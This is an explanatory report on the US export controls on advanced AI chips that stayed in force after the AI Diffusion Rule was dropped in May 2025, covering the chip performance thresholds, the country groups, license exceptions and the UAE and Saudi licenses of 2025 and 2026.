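# US AI chip export restrictions that stayed in force after the AI Diffusion Rule was dropped

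## What did the May 2025 decision withdraw, and what did it leave standing?

The United States restricts exports of the most powerful AI chips, the processors that companies use to train and run large AI models. The restrictions began with China in October 2022 and were extended to several dozen more countries a year later. In January 2025, the US Commerce Department published the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required a license to export such chips almost anywhere in the world. On May 13, 2025, two days before exporters had to start complying, the department announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. The older restrictions stayed in force. Exporters operated under those restrictions and a separate January 2025 rule for chip factories until November 19, 2026, when a new regulation formally repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule and added its own controls.

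### How a US export control works

Congress gave the President power over sensitive exports in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and directed the President to use it mainly through the Commerce Department, according to *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency. Within Commerce, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the resulting rules, the Export Administration Regulations (EAR).

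The EAR can require permission for shipments from the United States, sales from one foreign country to another ("reexports"), and changes of user or use inside a single foreign country. They also cover some goods made entirely abroad. Under the foreign direct product rule, a foreign-made item falls under US control when its maker used US technology, software or equipment. This rule is very important for AI chips because factories in Taiwan make most of the leading American designs.

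A control can attach to four things:

- **The item.** BIS keeps a Commerce Control List that gives each class of goods a code. AI chips are in 3A090, computers containing them in 4A090, and related products under codes marked ".z". Together these are the "advanced computing items". The suffix ".a" marks the more powerful chips and ".b" a weaker tier.
- **The destination.** The EAR sort countries into groups. Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5 hold countries of concern, and D:5 is the list of countries under a US arms embargo, China among them.
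- **The party.** BIS publishes an Entity List of named companies and bodies to which exports need a license.
- **The end use.** An exporter who knows that an item will help someone build weapons of mass destruction needs a license even if the item is otherwise free to ship.

A license is BIS's permission for a particular transaction. The exporter applies, and officials review the case starting from a presumption of approval, a presumption of denial or no presumption, as the EAR specify. A license exception is a standing permission in the EAR. An exporter who meets its conditions can ship without applying, though the conditions may include certificates, reports or advance notice to BIS. If no control applies, the exporter needs neither a license nor an exception.

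The 2023 rules control servers full of top-tier AI chips, but selling them to a Polish company does not require a license because of the destination alone, since Poland is in none of the three country groups. The seller still has to check whether the buyer is on the Entity List, what it will do with the servers, and who owns it. If the buyer's ultimate parent is in China, the sale needs a license. Under the AI Diffusion Rule, the sale would have needed a license or a license exception regardless of who owned the buyer.

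### What the AI Diffusion Rule would have done

BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the text of the rule, set a worldwide license requirement for ".a" chips and computers containing them, then eased it by country. The most favored group was the United States and 18 partners, including Japan, Germany, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. Companies based there could generally keep buying without a license once they certified that they would meet certain conditions. BIS kept its existing strict policy for China, the other D:5 countries and Macau. Everyone else fell into a middle group, where small orders could go ahead under a license exception, approved data center operators could buy more, and ordinary licenses counted against a cap for each country equal to roughly 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips through 2027. The rule also introduced BIS's first control on model weights, the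 numerical parameters that a model acquires in training. This control applied to closed models, those whose developers do not publish the weights, if their training took 10^26 operations or more.

### A rule on the books that nobody enforced

On May 13, 2025, BIS issued a press release, *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025). BIS reported that its head, Under Secretary Jeffery Kessler, had told enforcement officials not to enforce the rule (the non-enforcement policy). BIS also promised a regulation to formalize the rescission and, at some later point, a replacement.

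The May 2025 press release did not remove the AI Diffusion Rule from the Code of Federal Regulations. The rule had taken legal effect on January 13, 2025, and only its compliance date was still to come. It was also unclear what BIS had done, because it "announced" a rescission in the web version of the release but "initiated" one in the PDF version, dated a day earlier. When GAO asked, Commerce answered in January 2026 that it had started a rulemaking process but not finished it, and that the rule would remain in the Code until it did. GAO knew of no step that Commerce had taken in that process by May 2026.

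GAO reviewed whether the press release was a "rule" under the Congressional Review Act, a 1996 law that requires an agency to send each new rule to both houses of Congress and to GAO before it can take effect. Commerce argued that it was not, because it only told the public how Commerce would use its enforcement discretion, much as the Justice Department does when it changes which offenses to prosecute first. GAO disagreed because Commerce had set aside an entire regulation for every company, with no further step to come, whereas a prosecutor's priorities don't change anyone's legal duties. Commerce had also weakened its case by telling GAO that the policy would have a "significant positive impact on the marketplace and third parties". GAO concluded that the non-enforcement policy was a rule, that Commerce had to submit it to Congress, and that the AI Diffusion Rule was still legally in effect.

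The law firm Pillsbury pointed out that the government has five years to pursue a violation of export law, so exporters who ignored the AI Diffusion Rule in 2025 carried some risk for years afterward. It also cited General Prohibition 10, the part of the EAR that forbids dealing in goods with knowledge of a violation involving them. In theory, someone who later resold or serviced a chip shipped in violation of the dormant rule could also face legal trouble.

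The practical danger looks small. Pillsbury itself thought that companies could argue they had relied on the press release, and BIS did not change course after GAO's decision. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which repealed the rule, states that BIS had never enforced it.

### Why it was hard to tell what was left

The larger difficulty was that exporters could not simply skip the AI Diffusion Rule's text, because BIS had written much of it as edits to existing provisions of the EAR. From January 2025, the current EAR no longer contained the older versions of those provisions.

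The most important edit concerned ".a" chips. Before 2025, two provisions required licenses for them. Section 742.6 covered shipments to countries in groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, except those also in the friendlier groups A:5 or A:6. Section 744.23 covered shipments to buyers anywhere whose headquarters or ultimate parent was in a D:5 country or Macau. The AI Diffusion Rule replaced both with a single paragraph in section 742.6 that applied worldwide, which made the country list and ownership test unnecessary. The weaker ".b" chips kept their country list in the next paragraph. Without the worldwide paragraph, section 742.6 would have required a license to send the weaker chips to China but not the stronger ones.

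BIS cannot have intended that, and lawyers did not read the announcement that way. Kirkland & Ellis told clients in *BIS Rescission of the Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Framework* that the rules from before the AI Diffusion Rule remained in effect, including those for all three country groups and for companies with Chinese parents. Baker McKenzie was a little more cautious, noting that the text of the EAR had not changed and writing that the announcement "appears to restore" the earlier position for compliance purposes.

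Chip companies were less sure. Export Compliance Daily's *State of BIS AI Chip Controls Is 'Incredibly Unclear,' Industry Officials Say* (2025) covered a June 2025 meeting of a BIS advisory committee, where Aaron Woolf of the Semiconductor Industry Association reported that some members did not know whether the 2022 and 2023 chip rules still applied. Others had heard that they could still use the AI Diffusion Rule's license exceptions, even though the rule was supposed to be on its way out. "It's really scary to me," said Felice Laird, a consultant and former Commerce official. "Either fix it or don't." She said she would advise clients to follow the regulations as published.

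BIS cleared up the ownership question on May 31, 2026, more than a year after the press release. Its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed that buyers with a headquarters or ultimate parent in a D:5 country or Macau still needed a license wherever they were. BIS reasoned that the non-enforcement policy didn't cover this requirement because it dated from November 2023, before the AI Diffusion Rule. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) traced all the uncertainty to the move from one section to the other.

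Baker McKenzie had assumed that the old provision in section 744.23 was back, but BIS cited the new worldwide paragraph and said it would keep enforcing that paragraph against one class of buyers. On this reading, BIS was applying part of the AI Diffusion Rule's own text and ignoring the rest, rather than reviving the old provision. That fits GAO's view that the text was still law. Read literally, the loosely drafted guidance could mean that BIS had stopped enforcing the paragraph against all other buyers, including a local company in a D:4 country that had needed a license since 2023. But BIS framed the question around buyers outside the countries that already had a license requirement, so it evidently assumed the older country list still applied.

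The AI Diffusion Rule had also made changes that BIS did not mention in its press release. It had extended the foreign direct product rule for AI chips from the three country groups to "worldwide", which affects whether a chip made in Taiwan and sold in, say, Brazil is under US jurisdiction. It had lengthened the list of facts that exporters must give BIS when they use one of the older license exceptions, and had split an October 2024 program for trusted data centers into two. The law firm Morrison Foerster observed in *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* that the press release also did not mention the control on model weights. Baker McKenzie thought that control had "effectively been removed", which seems right, since there was no earlier version to return to.

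It was reasonable to assume that BIS would enforce the requirements that predated the AI Diffusion Rule but not those the rule had added. BIS's reasoning in 2026 supports this assumption, though the bureau never stated it as a general principle.

### The controls that survived

BIS published three guidance documents with the press release. They covered the use of US chips to train AI models for Chinese companies, the use of advanced Chinese-made chips such as Huawei's Ascend series, and the warning signs of smuggling. The documents explained how BIS interpreted end-use controls and prohibitions already in the EAR, and were not themselves regulations, as Morrison Foerster noted. Two of them appear in the table because they interpret these existing rules.

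| Control | Date | What triggers it | Whom it reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip controls for China | October 2022; revised chip thresholds October 2023 | Sending an advanced computing item to China | Any buyer in China |
| Wider country list | October 2023 | Sending an advanced computing item to a country in D:1, D:4 or D:5 that is not also in A:5 or A:6 | Buyers in several dozen countries |
| Headquarters test | November 17, 2023 | A buyer with its headquarters or ultimate parent in a D:5 country or Macau | Those companies and their subsidiaries anywhere outside the United States |
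| Foreign direct product rule for AI chips | October 2022; wider from October 2023 | Use of US technology, software or equipment to make the chip abroad | Foreign chipmakers and resellers |
| Controls on chipmaking equipment and high-bandwidth memory (fast memory that AI chips need) | October 2022 for equipment; December 2024 for memory and more equipment | Sending the listed tools or memory to a restricted destination | Chipmakers and other buyers in China and other countries of concern |
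| Foundry rule | January 2025 | Export of certain advanced chips, which the maker must presume to be controlled AI chips | Chip factories, packaging companies and the designers who order from them |
| Entity List | Older than the chip rules | A listed company or body as a party to the transaction | The listed parties |
| End-use controls | Older than the chip rules; policy statement on AI training May 2025 | Knowledge that an item or service will support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence | Exporters, data center operators and US persons who provide support |
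| General Prohibition 10 | Older than the chip rules; guidance on Chinese AI chips May 2025 | Dealing in an item with knowledge of an export violation involving it | Anyone who buys, sells, uses or services the item, in any country |

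## Which chips did the 2022 and 2023 rules still control?

The AI Diffusion Rule changed where exporters needed a license to send AI chips, but not which chips were controlled. The definition of a controlled chip dates from October 2023, and BIS reprinted it with the same performance thresholds in *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). The thresholds cover the chips that companies use to train large AI models, from Nvidia's A100 of 2020 onward. They exclude a few chips that Nvidia designed to fall just below them.

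### The 2022 test and how Nvidia got around it

BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) created the entry for AI chips, 3A090, and required a license to send them to China. BIS wanted to limit China's use of AI in weapons design, military planning and surveillance. A chip fell under 3A090 if it met both of these conditions:

- **Bandwidth.** It could exchange data with other chips, not counting memory, at 600 gigabytes per second or more, adding up both directions.
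- **Speed.** Its speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation, came to 4,800 or more. A chip could reach this with 600 trillion 8-bit operations per second or 300 trillion 16-bit ones.

The bandwidth condition made some sense because a fast chip with slow connections is less useful for training large models, which takes thousands of chips that constantly exchange results. Nvidia's A100 barely met both conditions, with a speed score of 4,992 and links that ran at 600 gigabytes per second.

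The 2022 rule controlled only chips that met both its computing performance and link speed thresholds, so Nvidia could avoid it by slowing a chip's links. In late 2022 it began selling the A800 in China, which was an A100 with its links slowed to 400 gigabytes per second. In 2023 it followed with the H800, a version of the newer H100 with links cut from 900 gigabytes per second to 400. The H800 needed no license, even though it could do the arithmetic for AI training about three times as fast as the A100, which did need one.

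A year after the first rule, in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), BIS said it had learned of uncontrolled chips with "nearly comparable AI model training capability". That description fits the A800 and H800. The Chinese company DeepSeek later reported training its V3 model on about 2,000 H800s, which gives BIS's view some support. The bandwidth condition ended on November 17, 2023, so slowing a chip's links no longer kept it outside the controls.

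### Total processing performance and performance density

The 2023 rule uses two measures. The first is total processing performance (TPP):

**TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation**

MacTOPS is how many trillion multiply-accumulate operations the chip can do per second. In each one, the chip multiplies two numbers and adds a third, which is the basic step in running a neural network. Chip companies count this as two operations in their data sheets, so "2 × MacTOPS" is usually the advertised speed. The bit length is the number of bits in the longer of the two numbers being multiplied. If a chip has several processing units, the exporter adds up their scores.

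Multiplying by bit length puts different number formats on one scale. A chip can often do 8-bit arithmetic twice as fast as 16-bit arithmetic, and its TPP is then the same for both. Where the formats give different scores, the highest one counts. Exporters must use the theoretical peak speed that the manufacturer claims, but they leave out the extra speed that some chips gain by skipping zeros ("sparsity"), which often doubles the figure in Nvidia's advertising.

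The 2022 rule was less clear because it defined bit length by the largest input *or output* of an operation. AI chips often multiply 16-bit numbers and keep the running total in 32 bits, so a strict reading could have doubled their scores. Companies told BIS that the score could be calculated in more than one way, and BIS responded by counting only the inputs to the multiplication.

The second measure is performance density:

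**Performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area**

A die is the piece of silicon that holds a chip's circuits. The applicable area, in square millimeters, includes only dies that do processing and have non-planar transistors, the three-dimensional kind used in advanced chips.

BIS added density to stop buyers from getting around the speed limit with a larger number of small chips. If Nvidia cut an H100, which has a TPP of about 15,800, into eight equal chips, each would score just under 2,000, far below the 4,800 limit. But speed and area would shrink together, so the density would stay at about 19. The 2023 rule would therefore still put each chip in the top tier. Ten equal chips would escape 3A090, because each would score below 1,600 and the rule doesn't cover chips that slow at any density, but the buyer would have to connect all ten to replace one H100.

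### The thresholds

The rule text puts a chip in 3A090.a, the top tier, if it has either:

- a TPP of 4,800 or more, or
- a TPP of 1,600 or more and a performance density of 5.92 or more.

It puts a chip in 3A090.b, the weaker tier, if it has either:

- a TPP of at least 2,400 but less than 4,800, and a density of at least 1.6 but less than 5.92, or
- a TPP of 1,600 or more, and a density of at least 3.2 but less than 5.92.

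These conditions overlap, so the result for data center chips is easier to see as a grid. Each range includes its lower limit but not its upper limit.

| TPP | Density below 1.6 | Density 1.6 to 3.2 | Density 3.2 to 5.92 | Density 5.92 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1,600 | Not in 3A090 | Not in 3A090 | Not in 3A090 | Not in 3A090 |
| 1,600 to 2,400 | Not in 3A090 | Not in 3A090 | .b | .a |
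| 2,400 to 4,800 | Not in 3A090 | .b | .b | .a |
| 4,800 or more | .a | .a | .a | .a |

### Four Nvidia chips

The next table applies the formulas to the A100, the H100, the H20 that Nvidia made for China after the 2023 rule, and the Blackwell-generation B200. Speeds are for 16-bit arithmetic without sparsity, in trillions of operations per second. The B200's area is an estimate for its two large dies together.

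| Chip | Speed | TPP (speed × 16) | Die area (mm²) | Performance density | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 4,992 | 826 | 6.0 | .a |
| H100 | 989 | 15,824 | 814 | 19.4 | .a |
| H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 814 | 2.9 | Not in 3A090 |
| B200 | 2,250 | 36,000 | about 1,600 | about 22 | .a |

The A100 is 4% above the TPP threshold for the top tier and 2% above the density threshold. BIS evidently chose both thresholds with that chip in mind. The B200's TPP is more than seven times the threshold, so the uncertainty about its die area doesn't affect whether it is controlled.

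The H20's total processing performance (TPP) is 32 points below the 2,400 threshold for the weaker tier, 3A090.b. But a chip with that TPP still falls under 3A090.b if its performance density is 3.2 or more. Nvidia kept the density below that level by using the full-size H100 die with about 85% less arithmetic capacity. A chip with the same TPP on a die of 740 square millimeters or less would have needed a license or a license exception.

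The 2023 test no longer counts bandwidth between chips, so Nvidia could give the H20 the H100's full 900 gigabytes per second. Memory speed has never counted, and the H20's memory is somewhat faster than the standard H100's. This matters a lot when a model is answering users, because the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory repeatedly, which often limits its speed. The thresholds therefore made the H20 a poor chip for training but left it quite good for running existing models. Exporting it to China didn't require a license until April 2025, when the government imposed that requirement separately.

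A chip below the thresholds can also need a license because of the machine it will go into. The 2022 rule created a separate control on parts for supercomputers in China, which BIS extended in 2023 to Macau and the other D:5 countries. BIS defined a supercomputer as a system that can do 100 quadrillion 64-bit or 200 quadrillion 32-bit calculations per second within 41,600 cubic feet. An H20 can do about 44 trillion 32-bit calculations per second, so roughly 4,500 of them in that space would qualify. The control applies only when the exporter knows about the supercomputer. BIS was unsure how broad the control should be, and in 2023 it asked the public whether ordinary commercial data centers would increasingly meet the definition.

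### Data-center chips, gaming chips and the license exception

AI chips and high-end gaming graphics cards are closely related, and BIS did not want to require licenses for ordinary gaming hardware. How the rules treat a chip therefore depends on whether its maker designed or marketed it for data centers.

| | Data-center chip | Other chip |
|---|---|---|
| TPP of 4,800 or more | License | License exception available |
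| Lower TPP, but within the .a thresholds | License | Not in 3A090 |
| Within the .b thresholds | License exception available | Not in 3A090 |

Nvidia's RTX 4090 has a TPP of about 5,300, which puts it in 3A090.a, but it is eligible for the exception because it is a gaming card. Nvidia later released a slightly slower version for China, the RTX 4090 D, which has a TPP of about 4,700 and is outside 3A090 altogether. The L40, a data-center chip with a TPP of about 2,900 and a density of about 4.8, is in 3A090.b and is also eligible for the exception.

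The "designed or marketed" test is less precise than the numerical limits. Two chips with identical performance can be treated differently because of how the company sells them, and a buyer can put gaming cards in a data center however they are marketed. The 4,800 limit reduces the problem to some extent, since no chip above it is fully exempt from 3A090. BIS asked for suggestions on how to define the test more precisely.

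The exception is called Notified Advanced Computing (NAC). Under BIS's 2023 version, a company shipping an eligible chip to Macau or a D:5 country needed a written purchase order and had to notify BIS at least 25 days before the first shipment. BIS and other agencies would then review the notice and tell the company whether it could ship, which made NAC closer to a fast license review than to a simple notice. BIS expected about 3,000 notices a year. Companies could not use NAC for military customers or military uses in any country it covered.

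Shipments to the other covered countries did not require notice. In April 2024, BIS moved those shipments into a separate exception, Advanced Computing Authorized (ACA), according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing and Advanced Computing Items*. NAC stayed in place for Macau, the D:5 countries and companies headquartered in those places.

Exporters needed a license to send data-center chips in 3A090.a to any covered country. BIS presumed that it would deny license applications for China, until *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved some chips to case-by-case review.

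Exporters can't avoid these rules by putting a controlled chip in a larger product. A general-purpose computer falls under 4A090 if it contains even one 3A090.a chip. One company asked BIS to exempt computers with a single such chip, but BIS refused because exporters could then get around the control by building chips into computers. BIS does not treat every machine with a processor as a computer, though. A DNA sequencer, for example, belongs elsewhere on the Commerce Control List.

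The ".z" codes cover products that were already on the list for another reason, such as a server with strong encryption. In 2022, BIS extended the license requirement to anything on the list that matched the performance of a controlled chip or computer. Companies complained that their compliance software couldn't handle a product with two classifications, so in 2023 BIS added a ".z" paragraph to nine existing entries.

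### How the rules reach a chip made in Taiwan

All of this would mean little if US law applied only to chips shipped from the United States. The foreign direct product rule for advanced computing extends it to chips from foreign factories. Take a British company that designs a data-center chip with a TPP of 6,000, has it made in Taiwan, and sells it to a customer in the United Arab Emirates. The chip never enters the United States. Under the 2023 version of the rule, the analysis goes like this:

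1. **How was the chip made?** The rule applies if the chip is a direct product of certain US technology or software. It also applies if essential equipment in the factory, including testing equipment, is itself such a product. Advanced chip factories everywhere depend on equipment of this kind, so the Taiwanese chip meets this condition.
2. **What is the chip?** It has to be in 3A090, or be one of the related computers or components. A TPP of 6,000 puts it in 3A090.a.
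3. **Where is it going?** The seller must know that the chip is going to a covered country, or into a computer or other equipment going to one. The Emirates are in Country Group D:4 and in neither A:5 nor A:6, so they count. The chip is now "subject to the EAR".
4. **Does this sale need a license?** Being subject to the EAR only means that US rules apply. The seller then checks the license requirements, which in 2023 included one for 3A090.a chips going to the Emirates. The British company needs permission from Washington.

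A locally owned company in Poland would not meet the third condition, so this rule would not bring the chip under US control. A Polish customer with a Chinese parent would meet it, because the 2023 rule applied the headquarters test here too.

The rule can also apply to a chip's design before the chip is made. Chip designers typically use American software, and factories need the design files to make chips. In 2022, BIS therefore began requiring a license when a Chinese company sends certain designs for advanced chips from China to a factory abroad. It warned factories to check for that license because General Prohibition 10 bars them from working with designs that left China without one.

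The list of destinations that bring a foreign-made chip under US control has grown twice. In 2022, it covered only China. In November 2023, BIS expanded it to countries in groups D:1, D:4 and D:5 that are not also in A:5 or A:6, and to companies headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country. The AI Diffusion Rule then made it worldwide. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) points out that BIS kept this change when it repealed most of the rest of the rule.

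Under the worldwide scope, a chip made in Taiwan and sold to a local buyer in Poland is subject to the EAR, including its end-use controls and limits on later resale, even though the sale itself may not need a license. BIS explained in 2023 that if a foreign-made item is not subject to the EAR, none of the EAR's other license requirements apply to it. The same chip could therefore be outside US rules altogether under the narrower scope, unless something else made it subject to the EAR.

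Companies raised two main objections to the foreign direct product rules, one being that foreign manufacturers would replace American technology to escape them. BIS declined to narrow the rules but promised to watch for this. The risk seems distant for advanced AI chips, because a factory would have to replace every essential American-derived tool and still produce competitive chips.

The other objection was that a manufacturer has to know a great deal about what happens to its products after selling them, such as who will end up with a chip and who owns that buyer. This objection is harder to answer, because the destination condition depends on what the seller knows, and a buyer can lie. BIS offered a model certificate that companies can pass along the supply chain, but cautioned that a signed certificate does not complete a company's checks. It also published warning signs, including an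 order from a company headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country for a product with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory. The January 2025 foundry rule went further and required factories to presume that certain chips are controlled.

### The 2024 control on memory

High-bandwidth memory is stacked memory that sits next to the processor, and China's own AI chips need it as much as Nvidia's do. In December 2024, BIS began to control it separately under 3A090.c, through *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls* (2024). The control applies to shipments to Macau and the D:5 countries, and it covers memory that transfers more than 2 gigabytes per second for each square millimeter of its package. It does not cover memory already packaged with a processor if the combined chip's main function is processing. A finished H20 therefore stayed outside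 3A090.c, but the same memory sold separately to a Chinese chipmaker was covered.

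## Which countries still needed a license?

After May 2025, exporters still needed a license to send the most powerful AI chips to 46 countries and territories, including China. The list, which dates from BIS's 2023 chip rule, included the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia, Kazakhstan and Vietnam, but not India, Malaysia or Singapore. For about half of the list, BIS presumed that it would approve applications. Even so, the requirement gave the US government a say in very large data center projects in the Gulf.

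### How BIS chose the countries

BIS did not draw up a new list for AI chips in 2023. It combined three groups that the EAR already used for other purposes:

- **D:1 (national security).** Most members are former Soviet republics or Asian countries with communist or formerly communist governments.
- **D:4 (missile technology).** This group covers most of the Middle East, including all six Gulf monarchies, as well as Pakistan and a few others.
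- **D:5 (arms embargo).** BIS takes this group from the State Department's list of countries under a US arms embargo.

BIS then exempted any country that also belonged to A:5 or A:6, two groups of favored partners. This helped only Israel, which is in both D:4 and A:6. Kazakhstan's membership in A:4, the group for countries that coordinate their nuclear exports, did not exempt it.

The country table in BIS's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740* had 48 entries under Group D in November 2024. Excluding Taiwan and Israel leaves 46 that needed a license. Taiwan is only in D:3, a group for chemical and biological weapons that the chip rule doesn't use, and Israel is covered by the exemption. The count should hold for May 2025, because the August 2026 table differs only for the UAE and Cambodia, and BIS moved both in 2026.

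Under its 2023 rule, BIS presumed denial of license applications for buyers in Macau and the D:5 countries, and approval for most buyers in the other listed countries.

| Region | BIS presumed approval | BIS presumed denial |
|---|---|---|
| Gulf | Bahrain, Kuwait, Oman, Qatar, Saudi Arabia, UAE | None |
| Wider Middle East and North Africa | Egypt, Jordan, Yemen | Iran, Iraq, Lebanon, Libya, Syria |
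| Central Asia and the Caucasus | Armenia, Azerbaijan, Georgia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Tajikistan, Turkmenistan, Uzbekistan | None |
| Rest of Asia | Laos, Mongolia, Pakistan, Vietnam | Afghanistan, Burma, Cambodia, China, Macau, North Korea |
| Eastern Europe | Moldova | Belarus, Russia |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | None | Central African Republic, Democratic Republic of Congo, Eritrea, Somalia, South Sudan, Sudan, Zimbabwe |
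| Latin America and the Caribbean | None | Cuba, Haiti, Nicaragua, Venezuela |
| **Total** | **22** | **24** |

The membership of D:5 changes with US foreign policy. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs still listed Cyprus as a member in *Semiconductor and Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023), and Nicaragua was added later. BIS removed Cambodia on February 3, 2026, according to Mondaq's *Bureau of Industry and Security Issues Final Rule Removing Cambodia*. Cambodia stayed in D:1, so exporters still needed a license to ship AI chips there, but the destination no longer triggered a presumption of denial.

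In July 2026, BIS stated in *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) that this list still applied to top-tier chips. It was enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule's worldwide license requirement only for the three country groups, excluding countries in A:5 or A:6, and for companies that met the headquarters test. Morrison Foerster noted that BIS restored the older country requirement in the regulations in November 2026.

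### A list made for other purposes

The AI Diffusion Rule would have capped chip sales to India, Switzerland, Singapore and Israel as well as to the Gulf, according to the law firm O'Melveny's *Trump Administration Modifies Direction of Regulating AI Chips* (2025). After BIS dropped the rule, a company could send any number of top-tier chips to a locally owned buyer in India or Singapore without a license, unless the Entity List or an end-use control applied. It still needed a license to send the same chips to Kuwait or Uzbekistan.

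O'Melveny described the countries outside China as places that China could use as intermediaries to get banned technology. If that was the purpose, the list was poorly suited to it. Past concerns about missiles in a country are weak evidence of whether its data centers will pass AI chips to Chinese companies. The list also left out Malaysia and Singapore, which are major trading hubs with large data center industries. In November 2026, BIS decided that these two, along with Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, posed a higher-than-normal risk of diversion, and added all five.

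The list also drew complaints that it was too harsh. The law firm Arnold & Porter argued in *Moving Up the Country Ladder* (2026) that the EAR treated the UAE, a security partner, "like a serious diversion risk". Still, the UAE probably belonged on a list of countries where chips could be diverted, even though BIS had originally put it in D:4 because of missiles. When BIS improved the UAE's status in July 2026, it wrote that it was working with local authorities to stop illicit procurement networks from exploiting the country's position as a shipping hub.

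The 2023 rule changed little for Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Syria, which were already under much broader US restrictions. The new license requirement mattered most for the 22 countries in the middle column of the table, above all the Gulf states, which had the money and electricity for large data centers.

### How BIS decided applications

A presumption of approval does not guarantee a license. The Defense, State and Energy Departments can review applications alongside Commerce, and officials can ask for more information, attach conditions or decide that a buyer is too risky. The presumption also depends on who owns the buyer. A Kazakh company with a Chinese parent faced a presumption of denial, while a locally owned competitor could expect approval.

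For advanced AI chips, BIS used case-by-case review mainly for some sales to China and Macau from January 2026.

The AI Diffusion Rule's country cap of about 50,000 H100-equivalents, or 790 million TPP, would have applied to the Gulf states. BIS would have presumed approval up to the cap and denied applications beyond it, although it could double the cap for a country if its government gave suitable assurances. This text was still in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations, in June 2026. BIS never announced which standard it was using in the meantime, but its decisions in the Gulf are hard to reconcile with the cap.

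In October 2024, BIS opened its validated end-user program, previously used for trusted companies in China and India, to data centers in other countries. An operator could apply once, with details of its ownership, customers and security. If officials approved the data center, exporters could send it chips without a license for each shipment, but the operator had to file reports and accept inspections. The AI Diffusion Rule replaced this with two versions, one for companies based in the most favored countries and another that was open more widely. After May 2025, it was unclear what an operator could apply for, because the EAR contained only the versions that BIS had said it would not enforce. For its best-known Gulf approvals, BIS instead issued licenses in 2025 and created a separate list of approved UAE recipients in 2026.

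### The Gulf licenses of 2025

On May 15, 2025, two days after BIS announced it would drop the AI Diffusion Rule, US and Emirati officials signed an agreement in Abu Dhabi to build a five-gigawatt AI campus, according to the U.S.-U.A.E. Business Council's *U.S.-U.A.E. AI Collaboration Leaps Forward*. Five gigawatts is roughly the output of five large nuclear reactors. Reuters reported that month that a preliminary deal could let the UAE import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, a fifth of them for G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi. Nvidia announced that Humain, a new Saudi state-backed AI company, would buy several hundred thousand chips over five years, starting with 18,000 GB300s.

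Chip exports to both countries still required a license because both remained in D:4. The first large approvals went to Microsoft, an American company. In November 2025, Microsoft disclosed that it already had chips in the UAE equivalent to 21,500 Nvidia A100s, bought under licenses from the Biden administration. In September 2025, it had received licenses to ship GB300s equivalent to another 60,400 A100s. If Microsoft's conversion is based on TPP, the September licenses covered about 19,000 H100-equivalents.

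The local companies waited longer for approval. On November 19, 2025, six months after the Abu Dhabi ceremony, the Commerce Department authorized G42 and Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s each. According to its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*, both had to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements", which the department did not describe. It added that BIS was "engaging with the companies" about the requirements, which suggests that some details were still open when it announced the approvals.

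These were large quantities by the standards of the rule that BIS had just dropped. A GB300 processor is faster than a B200, which has a TPP of about 36,000. Even at the B200's figure, 35,000 processors come to:

**35,000 × 36,000 = 1.26 billion TPP, or about 80,000 H100-equivalents**

That is 60% more than the AI Diffusion Rule's basic limit on ordinary licenses for a whole country over three years, and each approval went to a single company. The true figure could be much higher, because Nvidia often uses the name GB300 for a module with two processors, and the department did not specify whether it was counting modules or processors. The comparison is imperfect because the rule also offered approved data center operators a separate, larger allowance, for which G42 might have qualified. Still, BIS evidently did not treat the country limit as binding.

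The approvals were modest, though, compared with what the governments and companies had discussed in May. G42 was approved for 35,000 chips, about a third of the 100,000 a year that Reuters had reported for it and 7% of the annual total for the UAE. Humain's approval was nearly twice its planned first order but a small part of its five-year plan.

It is much harder to tell how many of the chips arrived. Microsoft's 21,500 A100-equivalents were already in the country, but its later licenses and the approvals for G42 and Humain only permitted shipments. The Commerce Department published no delivery schedule with its November statement. BIS also has limited freedom to publish license data because, as it explained in the 2023 rule, the law requires it to withhold certain categories of information unless officials decide that releasing them is in the national interest.

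### The UAE leaves the list, mostly

On July 10, 2026, BIS moved the UAE from Country Groups D:3 and D:4 to A:5. Under the 2023 formula, that change alone would have ended the license requirement for sending AI chips there. BIS kept the requirement but exempted selected buyers.

Fourteen months after promising to rescind the AI Diffusion Rule, BIS used part of it to give the UAE additional license exception eligibility. According to the law firm Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Grants the UAE Additional License Exception Eligibility* (2026), BIS relied on the rule's worldwide paragraph for top-tier chips. For the weaker ".b" tier, it added the UAE by name to the country list.

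| Recipient in the UAE | License for AI chips after July 10, 2026 |
|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | Not needed |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, xAI and their subsidiaries | Not needed |
| G42 and its affiliate Core42 | Not needed until April 6, 2027 |
| MGX, a state-backed investment firm | Needed, but BIS "intends to favorably review" applications |
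| Everyone else, including other state-owned companies and government contractors | Needed, unless BIS approves the company for the list |

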